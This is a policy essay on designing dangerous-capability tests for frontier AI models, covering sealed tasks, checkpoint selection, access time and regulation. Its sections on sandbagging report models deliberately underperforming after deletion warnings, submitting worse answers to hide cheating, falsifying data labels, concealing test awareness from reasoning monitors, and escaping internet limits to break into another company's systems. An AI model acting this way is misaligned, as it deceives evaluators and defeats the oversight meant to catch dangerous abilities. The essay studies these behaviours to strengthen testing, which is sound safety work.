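Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023), which Bucknall and colleagues cite, proposes using the same tool to protect answers. Test questions are published with only the fingerprints of the correct answers, so outsiders can check an answer without getting the key. This protects very little for hacking tasks, because a developer could train on the task itself. A fingerprint also doesn't show that the sealed tasks are any good, or that the developer did not copy them during the test.

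### Two sets of secrets

Inspecting the training data would give more direct evidence than a gap in scores. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough, small-scale check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about five million pairs, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The search for similar meaning matters because, as *BAITBENCH* notes, a paraphrased question gets past a search for identical text, and so can a training set derived from the benchmark. A frontier model's training data runs to trillions of words, so an inspector would probably concentrate on the later stages of training, where a small amount of material can have a large effect.

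Such an inspection brings together two things that their owners want to keep apart. The developer does not want to show its training data, which is commercially valuable and may expose it to copyright claims. The assessor does not want to show its sealed tasks. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let $P_D$ be what the developer wants to keep from the assessor and $R_A$ what the assessor needs from the developer. $P_A$ and $R_D$ are the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual when

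$$P_D \cap R_A \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_A \cap R_D \neq \varnothing.$$

The developer may have no need for the tasks themselves. But it may want to watch the assessor's activity, to be sure that the testers stay within agreed limits and keep its secrets safe, and by watching it would see the tasks. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. They suggest three ways out:

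- A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.
- Cryptography could in principle prove that a developer had not recorded the questions. The authors knew of no existing work that achieved this.
- Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a computer chip, could run the test where neither side can look. An early demonstration handled only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the tester.

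An intermediary looks like the only one of these that a regulator could have relied on when they wrote. If the assessor only needs to find copied tasks, it could also run the sealed test first and then take the tasks to the developer's premises to search the training data for them. The developer's servers have already handled the tasks by then, so the assessor gives up little by revealing them, provided it does not plan to use them on that developer's models again.

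Apollo Research suggests ways to inspect training while protecting the developer's confidential information. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so inspectors could work on the developer's machines with strict limits on what they can take away. They could start with an old training run, or with only the data used between two versions of a model that behave very differently. Inspectors could also send instructions for automated grading and receive only the scores, although Apollo expects them to need some of the raw data to get those instructions right. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector can remember a trick that takes two sentences to explain. The usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement.

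Inspecting the training data can clear up an ambiguous gap. If inspectors find the registered tasks there with deliberately wrong solutions, innocent explanations become hard to believe. If they find nothing, the developer may still have left out the relevant files, so a clean inspection is not a substitute for held-out tasks.

### Secrecy and the chance to check

Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check for faults like those in the SWE-bench cases. OpenAI found those faults by reading the tasks, the automatic checks and the reference solutions, and by having five engineers review each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose no model could solve six of the 20 hacking tasks in a sealed set. The 60% model would then solve about 8.4 on average, and its chance of triggering the safeguards would fall from 87% to 28%. Nobody outside the assessor would know that the test was broken. A second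 team that does not work for the developer should therefore solve or at least review the tasks before any sealed test.

Secrecy can weaken elicitation too. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early outside audit by the group now called METR. Anthropic said it realised afterwards that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access to the model, even if the evaluators then have to rediscover some things themselves. A developer could also supply its best harness and general advice without seeing the tasks, which keeps most of the benefit.

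The assessor can publish most hacking tasks once it has retired them, along with the random string and the model's attempts. Researchers can then check the fingerprint, look for broken tasks and rerun the test on any model still available. Reruns on later models will be less reliable because those models may have been trained on the published tasks. Publishing tasks about biological weapons may never be safe. Bucknall and colleagues suggest less openness for more sensitive subjects, and accrediting evaluators whose work the public cannot see. A second accredited assessor could hold the sealed file, confirm the fingerprint and repeat a sample of the runs.

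## Models that underperform on the test

A model's score on a hacking test can be too low even when the developer has filed a strong plan, an assessor has written sealed tasks, and nobody has trained the model on anything like them. This is because a registered plan binds the company and its staff but does not control how the model behaves during the test. If the model could solve 12 tasks but solves only nine, the developer avoids the safeguards without breaking any rule.

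Strategic underperformance is called sandbagging, which OpenAI's playbook describes as a model holding back because a strong performance would conflict with some objective. The developer may not know about the sandbagging, but it also has little reason to investigate, since a low score suits its interests.

### Telling sandbagging from other failures

Testers can't tell from a score of nine out of 20 what caused it, so they have to read the failed runs and find out what changes the score.

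| Cause of failure | What the failed runs look like | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task, usually openly | A version without refusal training |
| Weak elicitation | The model tries, then runs out of tokens or lacks a tool | A larger budget or a better harness |
| Deliberate training by the developer | The model tries and does badly on one kind of task | A different kind of task, or further training |
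| Sandbagging | The model gives wrong answers or stops early, sometimes after finding the right answer | Removing the model's reason to score low |
| Lack of ability | The model tries and gets stuck on a hard step | None of these |

Refusals are the easiest kind of underperformance to deal with. OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer hacking requests. But a model can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without refusing anything, and if it does this well, the result looks a lot like a lack of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, acknowledges that testers who see only a model's actions would struggle to tell whether it did badly on purpose.

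One way to separate the two is to run the same tasks twice and, in one version, tell the model that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by OpenAI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that included a hidden note warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

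A smaller drop takes more tasks to detect. If a model solves 60% of tasks normally and 45% when a high score has a consequence, the difference is about three standard errors with 200 tasks in each condition, but only about one with 20. The comparison also assumes that the model performs at its full ability when no consequence is mentioned. A model that infers a bad consequence anyway would underperform in both conditions, and the difference would disappear.

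### What sandbagging requires

To sandbag on a real capability test, a model must recognise that it is being tested and expect a high score to lead to an outcome that conflicts with one of its goals. It must also be able to fail selectively, because failing every task invites scrutiny. In the 20-task example, it needs to fail only three of the 12 tasks it could solve.

Recent models often meet the first condition. O'Brien cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

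For the second condition, most demonstrations depend on the experimenters, who supply the consequence and sometimes the goal. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, but the goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. An ordinary hacking test contains no such goal and no warning about deletion. Models also misjudge what a test is for. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of one of Apollo's sandbagging tests in about 70% of samples.

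There is also some evidence of selective failure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding that it had cheated, not that it had a dangerous ability, but hiding either takes the same kind of judgement about which score would seem normal.

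Pre-commitment could make the first two conditions easier to meet. If the developer publishes its plan, later models may learn from their training data what the test looks like and that ten successes trigger safeguards. They would not need to memorise any answers. A fixed format can also make a test easy to recognise, because few customers ask a model to find a piece of text hidden in a small computer system.

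This argument is mostly theoretical, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the model is less likely to recognize a test when the tasks are realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. In Apollo's purpose-built test environments, the figure was 41% to 51%, depending on how much reasoning the model did. The two teams measured awareness differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An assessor could still register which skills the sealed tasks will cover and then make the tasks look like everyday security work.

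### The GPT-5.5 result

In April 2026 Apollo published seemingly reassuring results from tests of a near-final version of GPT-5.5, in which the model understood that a high score might lead its developers to remove the ability being tested or block its release. On two variants of a question-and-answer test, the model scored 100% both with and without that incentive. On another test, which gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

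Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. In the test with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought this was a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In some traces, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". None of the samples without the incentive showed such signs, so the model probably recognized the test from the incentive rather than from the questions.

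These results could mean that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag in this kind of situation, or that it detected a test for sandbagging and answered correctly to pass.

The samples in which the model did not voice clear suspicion help a little. They made up 48% of the total. Even if every wrong answer came from them, their error rate would be

$$\frac{0.4\%}{0.48} \approx 0.8\%,$$

so the model scored at least 99% there as well. That counts against the idea that only openly suspicious samples produced good behaviour. It does not rule out suspicion that the model never wrote down.

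The result also covers only questions that the model could obviously answer. Apollo knew what full effort looked like, so any drop would have stood out. Hacking tests, by contrast, are run because nobody knows the model's true ability beforehand. I would treat the GPT-5.5 result as modest evidence that the model lacked a strong tendency to sandbag, but not as evidence of its hacking skill.

### Newer models

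Results since then have not settled the matter. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, the model's accuracy did not fall. The model voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, but Apollo warned that this decrease could mean either that the model was less aware or only that it showed its awareness less. Anthropic reported no instances of sandbagging in the monitoring it published with Claude Mythos 5.1, but it found significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

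Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo had three days to test a near-final version, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of them. Misbehaviour was rare. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model was highly aware of being tested and the testing period was short. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra could underperform without being noticed by specialised monitors when testers told it to, but did not show that it was inclined to do so.

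When a model shows signs of knowing that it is being tested, a regulator could treat its score as a lower bound, like a score that is still rising at the token limit, unless the developer has other evidence that the model tried. This would be better than discarding every such result, which would leave the regulator with few results.

### Doing what the grader rewards

The second explanation for GPT-5.5's clean result is that the model gave the answers it thought the testers wanted. This is hard to examine by asking the model or changing its instructions, because a capable model may recognise that it is still being tested. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders, the automated systems that score their answers during training.

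Researchers trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 synthetic documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They ran the experiment on an early and a late checkpoint of o3 from a training run without safety training.

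| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The difference matters more than either rate alone. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common than it had been before, probably because so much reading about honesty had an effect of its own. For their wider set of coding tests, the team used the gap in log-odds, which does not shrink when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%:

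$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

On that scale, the gap here grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The team also tested the method on models it had trained to please a known party, and on short coding tasks the method correctly identified that party.

Safety training might have changed the results, and the study did not measure sandbagging. In a capability test, a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward will usually try to score high, because graders mostly reward success. It would score low only if it predicted that the testers preferred a low score. The finding is more worrying for safety tests, where such a model could behave well for as long as it predicts that someone will grade its behavior.

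But the method could be used to test for sandbagging directly. Højmark and colleagues suggest using it for other tendencies that awareness makes hard to measure. An assessor could train one copy of the hacking model to believe that high scores lead to restrictions and another to believe that they lead to release, then compare the two on sealed tasks. The assessor would need permission to train the model and would have to check that the copies had adopted the new beliefs, since in some of the original environments the models seldom recalled the beliefs they had been trained to hold.

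### Reading the reasoning

Access to reasoning traces is the most common remedy and takes the fewest resources. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release and helped METR determine that it was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review caught many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could detect misbehaviour.

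Traces are most useful when a task is too hard to do without them. METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. Traces contain less evidence when the questions are simple. AISI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could, without writing any reasoning, solve mathematics problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and its later tests suggest that Astra may have raised this about tenfold. An assessor should therefore trust the traces from a 20-hour hacking exercise more than those from a quiz.

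Even on longer tasks, the traces are incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. Opus 4.6, which identified tests 80% of the time in AISI's work, disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. OpenAI also found that late in one training run, some models reasoned about graders so elaborately that researchers could not tell whether the models believed they were in an alignment test.

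A registered plan can specify in advance how to handle suspicious traces. METR's procedure for failures with an easy fix would also work well here, with any task the model appears to have failed on purpose counted as a success. False alarms would put developers at a slight disadvantage by inflating the model's score. If a model solves 80 of 200 tasks (40%) and the monitor wrongly flags one in 20 of its 120 genuine failures, the model's score would rise to 43%, still well below the threshold.

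### Further training and comparison across checkpoints

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving models practice on similar tasks before testing, which could also expose sandbagging. If a little practice raises the score from 45% to 60%, the model probably had most of the ability already. The developer would have to add the safeguards whether the model had been sandbagging or was only unfamiliar with the format, so nobody needs to know why the first score was low.

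The assessor could estimate how much the practice itself teaches by giving the same practice to an older model known to be weak at hacking and seeing how much of the gain appears there. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for fine-tuning access as a minimum but does not test whether fine-tuning cures sandbagging. More generally, Højmark and colleagues caution that training against bad behaviour may change what the model believes its graders reward in that setting while leaving the underlying tendency in place.

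Comparing checkpoints needs no extra training. If a model's general programming skill rises steadily over several months while its hacking score falls from 60% to 45%, the model may be holding back, or the developer may have removed hacking material from the training data. The comparison fails if the model has held back from the start, or if it began to hold back just as its real ability was growing, which would look like a plateau. Scores on other tests provide a partial check. When cheating spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

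### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which used these methods. That work found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%, so reading the traces alone would have missed most of the awareness.

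The more useful experiments alter a model's awareness that it is being tested, because detecting that awareness does not show that it changed the model's behaviour. When Apollo and OpenAI removed test-aware reasoning from o3's traces, the rate of covert actions, in which a model conceals important information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of awareness in two of its models and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase. These experiments measured conduct, but an assessor could also suppress awareness during a hacking test. If the model's score then rose, that would be strong evidence of sandbagging.

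An unchanged score would be weaker evidence. The method might have missed the relevant signal, or the interference might have reduced the model's skill about as much as it restored its effort. The interference also makes the tested model slightly different from the one the public will use.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's activations by default whenever sandbagging is reasonably suspected. It also wants them to have any tool the developer itself uses to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo runs such evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the figures from Mythos Preview support its case. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers are already expected to minimise the risk of sandbagging when they draw out a model's abilities. The code's definition of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes reasoning traces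 and, where appropriate, activations.

### What only the developer knows

All of these checks depend on what the developer shares. AISI had full reasoning traces for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the two older models it used for comparison. When Apollo tested Astra, it had to compare Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's because it lacked Sol's traces. Gaps like these make trends hard to follow, even if the developer had an ordinary reason for each one.

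The developer also decides what to train against. If it penalised a model for writing that it was in a test, the model's reasoning traces would look cleaner but be less useful to an assessor. METR commended OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, for monitoring the model's use inside the company and for sharing incidents, some of which involved attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was visible, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Restraint in training may not be enough to keep the traces informative. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's traces revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's had.

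An assessor cannot learn from a test whether the developer trained against the traces, so METR started asking developers. For GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked the company to complete a checklist too, to confirm the assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend.

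Outsiders have seen little of these checklists. METR could not publish Anthropic's responses, and Sato, who worked on the GPT-5 evaluation, said the checklist's specific language was among the redactions from the public report. OpenAI could also legally block METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. OpenAI did not change METR's conclusions, but METR cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

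A regulator could require the developer to file a signed version with the registered plan and update it before release, with penalties for false answers. That would deter a developer from lying about its training, but it would not reveal sandbagging that the developer had never looked for. A developer can easily sign "We know of no sandbagging" after a careless search, so it should also have to state which checkpoints it examined, what methods it used and how many suspicious runs it found.

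## Choosing the checkpoint and the release date

A developer that has registered a strong plan and answers every question about its training honestly still chooses which version of its model to submit, and when. It may finish training with several good candidates for release. Suppose the developer with the 20 hacking tasks has five checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 60%. It runs the registered test on all five and submits the one with the lowest score. The five scores vary by chance, and the lowest averages about 47%, below the 50% trigger.

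For a test with $n$ tasks and a true success rate of $p$, the lowest of five scores averages roughly

$$p - 1.16\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of one score, and 1.16 is the average number of standard errors by which the lowest of five scores falls below the mean. With 200 tasks, the lowest score averages 56%, so the developer gains much less.

| Checkpoints tested | Average lowest score, 20 tasks | Chance that at least one avoids the trigger, 20 tasks | Average lowest score, 200 tasks | Chance that at least one avoids the trigger, 200 tasks |
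|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 13% | 60% | under 1% |
| 5 | 47% | 49% | 56% | under 1% |
| 27 | 38% | 97% | 53% | about 4% |

If an assessor picks one of the five at random, its score averages 60%, however many checkpoints the developer has. As with repeated adjustments to the training, the real effect is somewhat smaller because the versions are so alike. Comparing candidates is a normal part of building a model, but reporting only one of the scores is a problem.

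### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The last row uses 27 checkpoints because Meta once tested that many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test many private versions at once and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images. They counted ten from Google.

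The companies wanted high scores here, but the statistics are the same. To measure the benefit of submitting several versions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations are a weaker guide to the size of the gain, because the paper gives it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

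LMArena disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena's estimate of the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank to zero as new votes arrived. LMArena also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

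LMArena's argument about new votes is better. A model that got lucky in private testing keeps collecting votes after its release, and these gradually correct its score. LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A dangerous-capability test has no such correction unless somebody tests the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks before its release.

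Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena had a reputation to defend. Neither interest affects the case for the paper's main remedy, a ban on withdrawing scores. If the developer in the hacking example had to report all five results, a reader could also see the other four, which were probably higher than the one it submitted. Singh and colleagues also suggest a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

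### Letting the assessor pick

With full disclosure, the developer still decides which checkpoints to test. An assessor would need to know which checkpoints exist to make that choice instead.

The developer would therefore log every checkpoint it saves, recording the date, the earlier checkpoint it came from, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. It would send each entry to the assessor immediately so that it could not rewrite the log later. The assessor would then choose a checkpoint from the log, and someone would check that the fingerprint of the file running on the test servers matched the entry.

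Developers can't anticipate a random choice, but it can easily miss the most capable checkpoint. If one of 20 logged checkpoints is much more capable than the rest, three random draws include it only 15% of the time. A targeted choice does better if the assessor has some evidence of where to look, such as a jump in general programming scores, but that evidence usually comes from the developer. An assessor could combine the two methods by taking the latest checkpoint, the one with the highest programming score, and one at random.

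Testing several checkpoints creates the opposite bias if the assessor acts on the highest score. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 40% has a 24% chance of triggering the safeguards in one 20-task test. If the assessor tests three such checkpoints and acts on the best result, the chance rises to 57%, and the developer could fairly object. Using 200 tasks largely solves the problem, as does retesting the highest-scoring checkpoint on new tasks.

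An assessor that reaches the model over the internet cannot see which file is running, so someone has to do the fingerprint check on the developer's premises. Developers also often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the fingerprint, so the log has to record conversions too. The Chatbot Arena case shows why the check matters, since Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

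A dishonest developer could also leave checkpoints out of the log, for example by secretly starting a second branch of training from a saved checkpoint. Records of computer use would help detect this too. If a company's chips ran for ten million hours in a quarter and the logged training accounts for six million, the company should be able to explain the rest. This check would expose a large hidden training run, but a short round of fine-tuning uses so little computing power that it could pass for an ordinary experiment.

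### When the released model is stronger than the tested one

A developer can log everything and still release a model that nobody tested. Training often continues after the assessor has chosen a checkpoint, and engineers may add tools or a better harness just before launch.

OpenAI's o1 is an early example. OpenAI released the full version in December 2024, after running dangerous-capability tests on an earlier, weaker checkpoint. On some tests, that checkpoint did worse than o1-preview, which customers had been using since September. Testing early presumably avoided a rush before the launch, and OpenAI published the unflattering comparison. But readers learned little about the most the released model could do.

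An assessor could allow for later improvement by setting a lower trigger for early checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint solves 45% of the hacking tasks six weeks before release, and further training adds three points a week. The checkpoint would fall below the usual trigger of 50%, but the released model would solve 63%. To allow for those 18 points of improvement, the assessor would have to lower the checkpoint's trigger to 32%. This relies on a forecast of the improvement, which could be wrong if the developer changes the harness late.

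Under a safer rule, the developer must retest any version whose fingerprint doesn't match that of a tested version before releasing it. The retest can be short. If the assessor runs 200 tasks on the early checkpoint and 200 new ones on the final version, the difference in scores has a standard error of about five percentage points. The retest would therefore reliably detect a large improvement but could miss a five-point one.

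### Testing while training is under way

Assessors can also test checkpoints during training. In its proposal for outside assessments of training runs, Apollo Research distinguishes two ways to do it:

- In a client-run test, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests. The developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the full records.
- In an evaluator-run test, the developer gives the evaluator direct access to the checkpoints through an online interface. The evaluator can follow up on anything odd, so Apollo considers this version strictly more useful.

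Apollo thinks a model's tendency to pursue covert goals may be visible for a while in the middle of training and then stop showing, either because the model learns to hide it or because training removes it. A test of the final checkpoint cannot distinguish the two. Apollo is very uncertain whether this will happen, but argues that even a plausible chance justifies testing intermediate checkpoints.

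The evaluator needs to read the models' raw reasoning, possibly a lot of it. A competitor could use large amounts of that text to train its own model, so Apollo suggests the same precautions as for inspections of training data. In client-run tests, the developer also has to run an outsider's code inside its own systems. Apollo thinks automated code scans could deal with most of that risk.

Client-run tests need the least access, and Apollo says developers could start them right away. They have two serious weaknesses for a registered hacking test: the developer sees the sealed tasks, and it chooses which checkpoints to test and which records to send back. Evaluator-run tests with a complete log would avoid the second weakness, though the developer's servers would still handle the tasks.

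### How long assessors have

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that testers often get far less. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected individual figures from developers' and testers' reports with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the result. The table gives some of these figures and adds Apollo's time with GPT-6 Astra, taken from OpenAI's report.

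| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

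Many developers publish no figure, so these models may not be typical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly reports that access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. GPT-5 comes closest to the European standard. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7, 20 business days later.

Short access limits what testers can find. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually spot only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. The AI Security Institute once estimated that even its lightest, fully automated tests take one to two weeks if staff also check the quality and write a report. Its most thorough tests, which can include studies with human participants, take several weeks. Apollo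 declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments.

A minimum access period would help, but a developer could comply with it and still make it nearly useless. It could provide a weak early checkpoint for 17 days and the release candidate for only three, or limit queries per hour so tightly that the assessor cannot finish its runs. The period should therefore start only when the assessor has working access to a release candidate, fast enough to complete the registered plan.

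Charnock and colleagues also note that a model can change a lot over 20 business days, so a long access period makes it more likely that the tested version differs from the released one. One solution is to test a near-final checkpoint for most of the period, then retest the version the developer will release in the last few days.

### What counts as a new model

Most testing rules apply to new models, and developers choose their models' names. A company can release a large improvement as an "update" or call a minor one a new generation, so an assessor can't tell from the label whether the last test result still holds.

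The AI Security Institute proposed testing at points where risk is likely to have risen. These are when a model overtakes the previous best during training, and after significant changes to a released model, such as a link to web search, training for a specialised field, or a new service that lets customers fine-tune it. The institute also proposed testing after events outside the developer's control, such as the release of better agent software. These events are easy to overlook because the developer has changed nothing and the fingerprint still matches.

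Whether a jump in capability triggers a retest depends on which earlier version the update is compared with. Suppose the developer must retest whenever an update raises the success rate on the hacking tasks by five percentage points over the previous version. It tests a model at 45% and then issues four updates that each add four points. The model now solves 61% of the tasks, and no update has triggered a retest. If the rule instead compares each update with the last version that an assessor fully tested, the second update triggers a retest, at 53%. Developers issue small updates for ordinary reasons, so comparing with the previous version could let a large gain go untested without anyone planning it.

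The jump also has to be measured before anyone can decide whether to run the full test. Cheap public benchmarks can do that, but a developer that picks the benchmark after the update can pick one on which the score barely changed. The registered plan should name the benchmark in advance and list the changes that always require a retest, such as new tools or access to more computing time.

### Use inside the company before testing

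Developers usually use a new model internally before they release it, so tests just before release come too late to prevent problems during that period. METR has argued that possessing a powerful model already creates public risks, because someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals while working as an agent. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

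*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but could not question the model involved.

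The word "widespread" leaves a developer a lot of discretion. It could call access for 200 engineers a pilot, or give the model to a handful of people who each run thousands of copies. A rule could instead refer to the first time a model receives a specific permission, such as permission to edit the company's training code or run overnight without supervision.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a waiting period before developers use new models internally to improve their successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

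Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control of its AI, Häggström calculates, the waits would add 84 days in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long different measures would postpone two milestones. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges:

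| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates concern the pace of AI progress, but a wait also gives an assessor time to test a model before it is used to develop its successor. Fourteen days contain ten business days, half the European standard. A longer wait would serve this purpose better, as would a rule that makes research use depend on the test result as well as the date.

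The commitment's wording lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and when training has ended. Because the clock starts at the end of training, a literal reading would not clearly stop researchers from using a checkpoint saved two weeks earlier, which might be almost as capable. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends this, but a law copied from the commitment should cover checkpoints as well as finished models. The commitment also leaves out other internal work, such as writing ordinary software, where a model could still do damage.

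Amodei's proposed legislation would go further on this point by requiring companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Lifland supports that requirement.

### Releasing before a rule applies

New rules usually give existing products extra time to comply, which gives developers a reason to release early. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but models on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. A developer that released a model on August 1, 2025, therefore got two more years to comply than one that released a similar model two days later. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and did not change the 2027 deadline.

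A transition period is reasonable, because a developer cannot go back and document decisions it made years ago or rerun old training under new rules. A two-year period also matters less than it seems when companies replace their best models every few months.

The release date matters more if a new product can inherit an old model's status. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, whether before or after release. The advantage is that a developer's duties follow the model through all its updates. But a developer could argue that a much stronger system, built in 2026 on a model it released in early 2025, still has until August 2027 to comply. A regulator could prevent that by ending the transition period for any version significantly more capable than the one on the market at the starting date. For the hacking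 model, the threshold could be a gain of five points.

### Testing by the calendar

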